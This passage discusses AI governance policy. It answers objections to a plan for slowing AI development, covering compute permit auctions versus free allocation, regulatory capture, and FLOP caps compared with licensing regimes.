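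The response to Krier is that Plan A would allow ten more years of trial and error before superintelligence, while an uncontrolled race might allow only months. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that opposing technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets, but supports the plan because it expects enormous gains even from a slowed AI industry. The lost benefits are therefore a strong objection only for someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, and believing there is a one-in-ten chance is enough to make the objection weak.

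Krier also objects that caps would create "state-administered scarcity rents". Plan A includes a cap-and-trade system for new compute, in which companies need permits to add chips. If the government limits the number of permits, each becomes valuable. The treasury would collect that value if the government auctioned the permits, but giving them free to existing companies would reward those companies for having arrived first.

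This is one form of regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that limits on total FLOP are less vulnerable to it than licenses. A number can apply equally to every company, while a licensing agency can hold startups to a different standard from established firms. This is a good argument for a simple cap over licensing, but most proposed caps aren't simple. The draft treaty requires inspectors to approve mid-sized runs, and Dean and Larsen's allocation cap requires reviewers to judge what counts as capabilities research. Large developers can also influence how regulators count FLOP, as the Frontier Model Forum has tried to do.

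The AI Futures Project treats regulatory capture as an unsolved problem. *Suggestions For Further Work* predicts tens of trillions of dollars of economic pressure against regulation and calls for better designs for a regulator that could withstand it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* says the only experts with up-to-date knowledge of frontier models now work for the companies that would be regulated. Publishing their research would let outside experts check what the companies tell the regulator, but it would not stop the companies from lobbying.
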